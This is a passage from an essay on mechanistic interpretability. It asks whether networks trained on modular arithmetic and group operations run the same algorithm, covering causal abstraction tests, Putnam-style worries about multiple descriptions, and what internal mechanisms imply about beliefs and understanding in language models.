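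They converted each solution into a transformer and then trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers, under a constraint meant to preserve the algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between the sorting solutions and the other two.

This is good evidence that the test can detect known differences, at least on a small task. The middle value matches how people might describe these programs, as different methods that share a large step. But a score of 0.43 isn't enough to decide whether to count them as one algorithm or four.

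Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models of all sizes use another. The researchers made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the circuit, and compared their activity on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

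The result agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment. The two families also differ in training data and design, which could make their internal activity differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two models from different families known to share an algorithm would have been a useful control. A couple of pairs from different families also had higher congruity than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a reason.

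Their mathematical results also limit what the test can show. They prove that similar activity implies similar interpretations only up to a margin, which grows with the variety of networks that fit each interpretation. If a description is loose enough to fit very different networks, similar activity is weak evidence that two such descriptions are equivalent.

### Equivalence at a chosen level

Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence is trivial unless one fixes a level of description. Any two networks with the same outputs share at least one description, in which a single step leads from the input to the output. If that description is allowed, the two networks count as running the same algorithm simply because they compute the same function.

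Requiring a detailed description doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Suppose each network has a spare part that doesn't affect its output. In principle, one can pack all the numbers inside one network into a single number of unlimited precision and match it to the other network's spare part. This gives a perfect one-to-one translation between their internal states, but we learn nothing from it about how either network works. A useful definition therefore has to restrict which translations count.

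The coarsest description of the addition networks is their table of answers. Models A and B are equivalent at that level, but not if the output includes all 59 logits.

In practice, researchers choose the level when they decide which changes to a network leave its algorithm intact. That choice depends on the purposes that Blass and colleagues emphasize, but once it is made, the result depends on the networks. The exact definition also avoids the problem of the exam papers because it requires two sets of networks to be identical. If one set is identical to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is identical to the third. Real measurements have to tolerate some error, however, so small differences can still add up over a series of comparisons.

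### Matrices or cosets

Two teams had a similar dispute about the same kind of network, one trained to combine permutations of five objects. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and carrying out one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two rearrangements, which makes 14,400 possible pairs, and has to name the result. Researchers still use this task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the pairs and tests them on the remaining 8,640.

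Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks solve this task by storing a matrix (a square table of numbers) for each permutation and multiplying the matrices for the inputs a and b to get the matrix of the answer. The network then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

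In the researchers' main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the product of the larger matrices from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. But this product accounted for only 11% of the variation in the outputs of the neurons that handled those matrices. As with the clock, they hadn't fully explained how ReLU neurons multiply.

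They also studied networks trained on seven different groups (sets with a rule for combining their members). They concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, but that the matrices varied between networks, even when only the random starting point differed, which they call weak universality. They therefore don't count which matrices a network uses as part of the algorithm, just as researchers don't usually say that two clock networks with different key frequencies run different algorithms.

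In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup but reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron sorts permutations into a few classes called cosets. For example, one neuron might help determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 5. This happens only if the first permutation moves that object to the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5.

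The neuron assigns the first permutation one of five values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and assigns the second permutation the opposite value if the places match. The values then cancel, and the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with reversed signs becomes active. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the answer.

Over 99% of the neurons in the networks concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them very strongly. Several tests also gave the expected results. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which combines a neuron and its partner into one, greatly reduced the loss.

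Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. They also argue that the two algorithms can't be equivalent, because the possible sets of cosets don't correspond one to one with the possible sets of matrices. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but only seven basic types of matrix representation.

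Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified move a small set of vectors among themselves. The most common case has five vectors, spaced evenly in four dimensions. The many permutations that move a given vector to the same place form a coset. An input's contribution to a neuron has this structure exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions.

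For inputs x and y, one such group of neurons gives candidate z the score

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum covers all pairs of vectors b and b′ in the set, a is a fixed vector, and ρ gives the matrix for a permutation. Each term subtracts the similarity between b and the vector that the matrix maps b′ to. If z is right, the matrix leaves every vector in place. The most similar pairs are then those in which b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU is zero for these pairs. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others, and the network subtracts more.

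This also explains why networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The first type needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Checking an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove a network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but a correct explanation should allow a proof with less computation. They used theirs to build an idealized version of each network, calculated how far the right answer leads in that version, and bounded how much the real network could deviate from it. When the lead exceeds that bound, the real network must be right.

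Among 100 networks, this method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of these depart from the explanation in identifiable ways, and the researchers say they understand only about half of the networks. Their proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

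A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might exist. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the tests of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account can't describe, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore only limited support for an explanation, although failing them could have shown it was wrong. The same caution applies to the ablations in the addition networks.

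Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described part of one mechanism, at least in the networks that the unified account explains. The two original algorithms are still different, since a programmer could write one program that multiplies matrices and another that checks cosets.

Wu and colleagues did this by giving a more detailed description than either team. The McGill group's approximate Chinese remainder algorithm instead unifies the clock and the pizza by leaving out the details on which they differ. The group's simple neuron formula is closer to Wu and colleagues' approach because it describes individual neurons.

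### The clock and the pizza, level by level

Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm depends on the level of description. It also depends on whether one compares the algorithms as Zhong and colleagues defined them or the two networks they published.

| Level | Algorithms as defined | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| General template: combine several circles | Same | Same |
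| Input to the neurons at one frequency | Different: a circle or a disc | Both a disc, at the one frequency examined in Model B |
| Effect of a − b on the right answer's score | Different | Different |
| Individual weights | Not specified | Different |

The top and bottom rows are of little use to a realist, because correct networks all give the same answers and nearly all have different weights. To argue from Models A and B, the realist has to choose a level in between and justify that choice. The effect of a − b is a reasonable choice because it helps predict which sums fail when Model A has only one circle left. The general template may be enough for someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network needs.

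People choose the level to suit their purposes, as an interpretationist can point out, but their choice doesn't determine what they find there. Model A's correct logits depend on a − b whatever the purpose.

Sun and Toneva didn't run their test on clock and pizza networks, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The test would need some care, because the networks' key frequencies could determine the result. For example, Model B uses frequency 21, which is not among Model A's main frequencies, and a linear map can't convert a wave of one frequency into a wave of another.

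If the variants of each network kept its frequencies, each network would be closer to its own variants than to a network with other frequencies. The test would then separate two networks with different frequencies even if both ran the Pizza algorithm. If the variants used random frequencies instead, a Pizza network might be no closer to another Pizza network than to a Clock network, and the test could treat the two algorithms as one.

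A fairer version would compare clocks and pizzas with the same key frequencies, layer by layer. If the McGill group is right about the disc, these networks should look alike where the signal enters the neurons, and any differences should appear later, on the way to the logits.

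## Whether a network's workings fix a single correct description

Asking whether two networks run the same algorithm assumes that each runs a particular one. For a realist, a network's inner workings must determine which one. If the workings of a single network fit several incompatible descriptions equally well, examining them doesn't settle which algorithm the network runs, and the realist is no better off than someone who has only the table of answers.

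### The rock, the wall and the prime tester

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it. For example, a machine might switch between two states, A and B, every minute. Radiation and gravity keep altering a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If "A" stands for all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes of a seven-minute period, and "B" for those in the second, fourth and sixth, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. A different grouping would match the rock to a different machine.

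Putnam also considered machines with inputs and outputs. A rock can't run one of these, because it doesn't give the right outputs. But Putnam argued that any object that gives the right outputs runs every machine with the same pattern of inputs and outputs. If so, a network that adds modulo 59 runs the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a lookup table at the same time.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's grouping matches only what the object happened to do. An object runs a program only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. If a truck had driven past the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group. The grouping also leaves out any transitions in the machine's rules that didn't come up during those seven minutes.

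This requirement excludes the rock, but Chalmers shows that it is still too weak. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Now add to the first machine a record of all its past inputs and a dial that stays where it is set. Every history of inputs then leaves the machine in a different state, and one can pair each state with the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs. This pairing holds for every input the machine could receive, so by this standard the first machine is testing for primes, even though it does nothing with its inputs except record them.

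Chalmers's solution is to require that the program's state consist of several parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions affect one another as the program specifies. A few false matches remain, but only in objects where every part stores the whole previous state. Such an object with three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle makes a claim like Putnam's, that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules has the same structure as the program. He expects people to block this result with stricter definitions, but thinks they will miss the real problem, which is that a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks.

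Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose among several descriptions of an object, but says that whether the chosen description fits is objective. He seems right about the steps of a computation. Searle's point is stronger for what the symbols stand for, as with the electrical gate that computes OR or AND depending on what a high voltage means. Shagrir has also used cases in which one object runs several programs at once to argue that running the right program is not enough for having a mind.

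In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program over a limited time. This result matters less for the addition networks because anyone can run them on every possible input.

A more serious difficulty is that the quantities in a trained network rarely occupy separate regions. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the same 44 neurons supply both the cosine and the sine at frequency 14. Chalmers suspected that his condition was too strict, but he showed that without some such condition the structured programs become as easy to match as the unstructured ones. The modern debate is largely about how far one can loosen the condition.

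### Testing an algorithm by swapping its intermediate values

Many interpretability researchers now test claims about which algorithm a network runs by using causal abstraction, which checks whether changes to the network have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose causal abstraction as an account of what it means to run an algorithm.

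They illustrate it with a task in which the input is two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and compares them at the end. In their hand-built network, the first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they could hold the first variable. The test goes as follows:

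1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, such as 5, 5, 3, 8. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.
2. Run both on a second input, the source, such as 2, 9, 4, 4. The first pair no longer matches, and the first two neurons have the values 0 and 7.
3. Return to the base input and give the algorithm's first variable its value from the source. Now neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes yes.
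4. Make the corresponding change in the network by setting the first two neurons to 0 and 7 and leaving the other two alone. The network's answer also becomes yes.
5. Repeat this with many other inputs, and with the second variable.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree every time, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is stricter than requiring the same answers, because the intermediate steps have to respond correctly too.

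Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In a network that had learned the task from examples, Geiger's team found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two variables. The variables appeared only after the team rotated the axes used to describe a layer's activity. This kind of redescription is called an alignment map. The researcher converts the layer's activity with the map, swaps a value in the new description, and converts the result back.

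In a network that adds modulo 59, one could run 40 + 30 and 12 + 5, then replace the first sum's position on every circle with the second's. The answer should change from 11 to 17. But both the clock and pizza algorithms would pass this test, since both compute that position. Telling them apart would require testing an earlier variable too, such as the midpoint.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

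Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate explanation. The basic task was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and to give 1 if either is true.

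Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they deleted neurons and connections in every combination and kept the circuits that still gave perfect answers. There were 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of labeling its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The average was about 536 per circuit, or some 45,500 in all.
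- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for places in the network where the swaps described above worked every time. They found 159, with at least one for each candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one labeled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognized handwritten digits.

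These totals exaggerate the disagreement because they count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Sun and Toneva put all the alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. Counted that way, the 159 successes include only two algorithms, but even two conflict with the realist view that a network has a single correct description.

XOR is also unusually easy to explain in many different ways. It has only four input combinations, so a neuron's activity gives little evidence about which logic gate it implements, whereas a formula for a neuron in an addition network has to fit 3,481 input pairs. Nobody could repeat the full search on an addition network, since 512 neurons have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

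Some evidence suggests that larger networks can also have a unique smallest circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how six language models with the design of GPT-2 small complete sentences such as the one about John and Mary. In five of the models, which differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer, but no pair was enough in the original GPT-2 small. The researchers chose the threshold for what counts as enough, and with a stricter one some of the five models needed three heads. Once they had fixed the threshold, however, they could find the number of heads by experiment.

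### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues considered only simple ways of matching an algorithm to a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the alignment map to be arbitrarily complex. They proved that, under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task then passes the causal test on any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it. The inputs must also be countable, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

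The conditions suggest why this is possible. If every input produces a distinct activation in a layer, a complex enough map can identify the input from that activation and compute whatever the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can select a state that leads the network to the answer the algorithm would give. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to store the input and produce the answer.

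The experiments show that this also happens in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. The task with names used language models from the Pythia family. Nonlinear maps could match the algorithm even to the two smallest models, which had failed to learn the task, and the match was perfect for models of every size before any training.

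If Models A and B meet the conditions of the proof, each would count as both a clock and a pizza. The McGill group's evidence from Model B would no longer be convincing, because a map that can double angles would recover the clock's circle from the pizza's disc.

A network's internal states can still rule out some algorithms, however complicated a map we allow. If a network simply adds the two embeddings, 40 + 30 and 30 + 40 produce the same state from that point on, so no map can recover which number came first. The network therefore can't be running an algorithm that uses the order at a later step.

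Geiger and colleagues regard the proof as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, since the swaps test what would happen as well as what did. They accept that the network runs all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control it in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. In one of their examples, a circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs. No part of it computes whether the second pair matches, but one can infer this from the other two values. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore counts as comparing the second pair by itself, though many people would say that it doesn't.

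### A network that multiplies

A case from modular arithmetic is more encouraging for the realist. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen trained a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had used, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies of networks trained on multiplication had applied the ordinary Fourier transform and found all the frequencies present, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. This suggested that multiplication needs a less orderly method than addition.

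Nguyen first reordered the numbers so that multiplication became addition, using the equivalence that Power and colleagues had noted. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and Nguyen sorted the numbers by the exponent of that power, called the discrete logarithm.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding in a few frequencies (0 is evenly spread, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
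| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with more than 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The pattern appeared from about 80% of random starting points, and also for nine other prime moduli.

The same weights look disordered in one description and orderly in another, and both descriptions are accurate because neither transform loses information. But the apparent structure doesn't depend only on the choice of description. Once someone has chosen an order, the weights alone determine how concentrated the frequencies are, and random weights would look disordered in both descriptions.

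An analyst who tried enough orders could make almost any list of 112 numbers look smooth. But Nguyen took the order from the task, not from the weights, so there was no reason to expect it to suit 496 neurons unless the network had learned the structure of multiplication.

The numbering of the frequencies is still partly arbitrary. It depends on the choice of 3, which is one of 48 numbers whose powers modulo 113 give every number from 1 to 112. The network's key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. A different choice could turn 47 into 1, but there would still be four key frequencies. Davidson found the same harmless kind of relativity in temperature scales, and a realist can accept it.

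I would not go further than this kind of claim, because Nguyen's evidence only describes the shape of the weights and activity. The paper reports no ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, which would show whether the network depends on the four frequencies. The pattern also doesn't show that the network is a clock, despite the paper's title, because a pizza network would place the numbers on circles too.

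### Which restrictions come from the network

The usual way to limit this freedom is to allow only simple alignment maps, normally linear ones. This restriction isn't arbitrary, because every layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can directly use anything a linear map can extract from the current one. By this criterion, the pizza's disc and the clock's circle are different, because doubling an angle isn't linear.

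Linear maps can still give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but affects nothing else in the model. The test then swaps the value along the diagonal between this neuron's direction and the direction that controls the verb. Moving the value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both the gender and verb coordinates. If that is enough to turn "is" into "are", the test suggests that the model chooses its verbs by gender. The researchers found such false features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

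A realist can object that the extra neuron plainly does nothing, and that removing it could show this. The objection is a good one, but it means the swap test has to be combined with other evidence.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which changes of description are harmless when each concept corresponds to a block of several coordinates. They prove that one can redescribe each block internally and move its coordinates around without disturbing any causal abstraction built on the blocks, but that any redescription that mixes blocks disturbs at least one. If we treat each circle in an addition network as a block, the point where we start measuring angles makes no difference, but blending two circles can. The result takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't tell us how to divide a network into them.

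Another remedy is to favor compression by counting the length of the map as part of the description. The most contrived cases then lose their appeal. Putnam's grouping has to list the rock's states minute by minute, so it is no shorter than a record of what the rock did. Yip and colleagues tested compression directly in the addition networks when they bounded the neurons' error without running every pair of inputs.

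There is a causal reason to prefer short descriptions here, apart from any human taste for simplicity. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, weight decay removed the memorized answers and left a few waves, so a short description is more likely to match what such training produces. But simplicity can't settle every case. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account.

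Predicting new cases is a better safeguard, because the interpreter has no control over the outcome. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on sentences with names that weren't used to fit the maps, accuracy was low. A similar test for an addition network would fit a map on some of the 3,481 pairs and test it on the rest. This wouldn't catch every contrived map, since some of theirs did work on unseen examples that were more like the ones used for fitting. Proofs of performance, like those of Wu and colleagues for networks that combine permutations, have the same advantage, because the interpreter's preferences don't affect whether a proof is valid.

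Méloux and colleagues suggest using several criteria together. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that combining safeguards reduces the risk of contrived maps but doesn't remove it. Applying each criterion also requires choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and concluded that the evidence did not hold when those choices changed.

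A realist can use all these remedies without confusing preferences with facts, as long as the reasons for them come from the network, such as the weighted sums between layers or the effects of weight decay, and not from a wish for a tidy diagram. But the remaining criteria may not always leave only one description. If two conflicting descriptions passed every test, the realist could insist that one was correct even though nobody could detect which, or could admit that the network's workings don't determine which is correct. The second answer is more plausible, and Dennett gives it for the device that two people interpret as different Turing machines.

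Model B's pizza-like disc and clock-like scores belong to different stages of one calculation. A single description can include both, so Model B doesn't seem to be a tie of this sort.

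## From arithmetic circuits to beliefs and understanding in language models

Even if researchers agreed on every step by which Model A and Model B add, it wouldn't follow that either network believes or understands anything. Few people would say that a one-layer transformer, or a pocket calculator, believes that 40 + 30 is 11 modulo 59. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms bears on minds only if we add a premise about which inner workings amount to which mental states. Philosophers have recently proposed several such premises for AI systems, and the addition networks are small enough to test them on.

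### Understanding as a compact method

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding something as grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal state responds to the different ways a thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a state that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. State-of-the-world understanding adds facts that connect these concepts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. A model reaches the highest level, principled understanding, when it stops relying on memorized facts and instead produces them all with a compact circuit.

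Their main example of principled understanding is the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The trigonometric identities behind its method are true, one circuit replaces thousands of memorized sums, and the circuit correctly adds pairs that weren't in the training data.

A stored table of the same answers fails this test because nothing in it connects one sum with another. The pizza algorithm passes because its geometry is just as true as the clock's and it also covers every sum with one method. Beckmann and Queloz describe the network as a clock and suggest that it can encode the angle-addition formulas directly in the weights of its MLP layer, though nobody has shown this. Their verdict would still hold if the network used the pizza algorithm instead, because any compact general method would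 support it.

This principle lets the realist claim that the table and the clock differ mentally even though they give the same answer to every sum. An interpretationist can reply that understanding shows in new cases, and that a closed task with a complete table has no new cases. The difference between the clock and the pizza supports neither side.

It is also unclear what the network would understand. It receives arbitrary symbols, and because it adds modulo 113, its table of answers fits 112 ways of assigning numbers to them. If it has grasped a principle, that principle is the pattern common to all those assignments. A child who understands addition can also use it to count apples. Beckmann and Queloz note another limit, that the circuit stays fixed once training ends. They call this crystallized understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new rule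 from a few examples.

### Representations and attitudes

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) draw a more cautious conclusion from the same network, using it to argue against the view that language models are giant lookup tables. The early phase of training fits that view, but the later phases show that transformers can learn general, rule-like algorithms. This conclusion is about what such networks can compute, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about minds.

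They also set out three conditions that mainstream theories place on representation. An inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing, influences behavior in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. In an addition network, the position of the sum on each circle meets the first two conditions, because one can read the answer from it and accuracy collapses without it.

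The third condition is harder to apply because the finished network makes no mistakes. Errors occur only early in training or after damage, as when Model A had one circle left. Those errors count as misrepresentation only if the state has the function of standing for the sum. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training can give a state such a function, since training selects states for their useful effects. If that is right, Models A and B both represent the sum.

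In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that to understand what an AI system is doing, researchers need to know its attitudes to whole propositions, not just which individual concepts it represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it could have either one as a goal or merely as a supposition.

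Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a looser notion, the generalized propositional attitude. Even a thermostat has these attitudes, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. The addition networks very probably have them too. But because a thermostat meets this standard, meeting it doesn't bring the networks much closer to having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

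Chalmers's proposal is more useful for locating the difference between the two networks. He wants researchers to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes, and to extend it with the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible. For 40 + 30, the thought logs of Models A and B would both contain the judgment that the answer is 11. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the mechanism logs would differ. Whether the reasons would also differ is open to argument. Model A has a reason that Model B lacks if the pizza's midpoint counts as an earlier judgment that supports the answer, but they have the same reasons if the midpoint is only a stage of processing.

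Chalmers also points out that an interpreter can use more than behavior. Davidson's interpreter relies on behavior alone, but in 1974 the philosopher David Lewis described one who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter starts from the weights, the activations and the algorithm, and so can use everything researchers know about circuits. Chalmers says that nobody is close to having a complete theory of how such facts determine beliefs.

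### One belief, many uses

A person's belief usually affects many kinds of behavior, but the state for 11 in an addition network affects only one. Chalmers discusses a study that tested for this breadth in a language model by editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as would be expected if it had acquired a belief. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

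In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a toy network with slightly more breadth, a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59 when either number can be a variable, as in "b = 17, 14 + b". Some variables appeared only in the second place during training, but the network still got 99.6% of sums right when those variables came first. It also got 99.4% right on pairs of numbers that were left out of training in every form.

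In the one training run analyzed in detail, the vector entering the MLP layer was nearly the same whether a sum such as "14 + 17" was presented as numbers or as variables. Given only the attention layer's versions of two numbers, the MLP layer added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. Its preactivations matched the sums of two waves that the McGill group had described. This shared representation is a small case of what Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding. It also leaves a little more for an account in terms of beliefs to explain, though "it looks up the variables and adds" still predicts everything the network does.

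### How language models add

Language models are better candidates for having beliefs, because we can question them about almost anything. They can also add, but researchers don't agree on how. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that there is still no unified understanding of how they do it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers, to the small model Qwen3-4B. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must compute the carry into each column before writing any digits to the right of that column.

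In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the ones digits to 11. A pupil would start on the right and carry 1 twice to get 651. Wen and colleagues instead define a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For the hundreds column it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and its whole part, 1, is the number carried into that column.

In the model's last layer, the inner states varied smoothly with the potential. States with a potential of about 0.9 lay closer to those for the next carry than states with a potential of about 0.1 did. The researchers propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.98, a small overestimate turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2, and the digit comes out one too high. As this explanation predicts, they found that errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole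 number.

They also trained simple classifiers on the model's inner states. These could recover both the right digit and the digit the model wrote, even when the two differed. A realist who looks for beliefs in inner representations might conclude that the model knew the right answer all along.

Millière and Buckner caution that a system has to use information, as well as contain it, in order to represent it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a person with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Wen and colleagues corrected many errors by checking the decoded column sum against the decoded carry potential, but they supplied that check themselves. An interpretationist would start from the model's wrong answer. If the model usually got the same sum right when asked in other ways, the best overall interpretation might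 treat the error as a slip.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Two earlier studies examined simpler arithmetic and reached opposite conclusions about some of the same models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all four arithmetic operations. In their main model, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to account for most of its performance.

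They then looked at which problems made each neuron active, and 91% of these neurons fit a simple rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, which together makes it the answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table.

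In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. All three represented each number on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 share a point on the circle for 10 but lie at different places along the line.

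To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the original number. If the helix contains the information the model needs, the score of the original answer should recover. Restoring the original state raised that score by up to 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

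In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the clock, but a helix for the sum isn't enough to establish that, because a pizza network also produces waves in a + b before it scores the candidates. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that would multiply sines and cosines, which Nanda and colleagues didn't isolate either. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods the models use.

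The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every tenth number can be described as following a heuristic, as in one account, or as reading a circle, as in the other. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has roughly the same function as the helix's straight line. Both accounts also resemble the McGill group's general scheme, in which a network combines several coarse tests.

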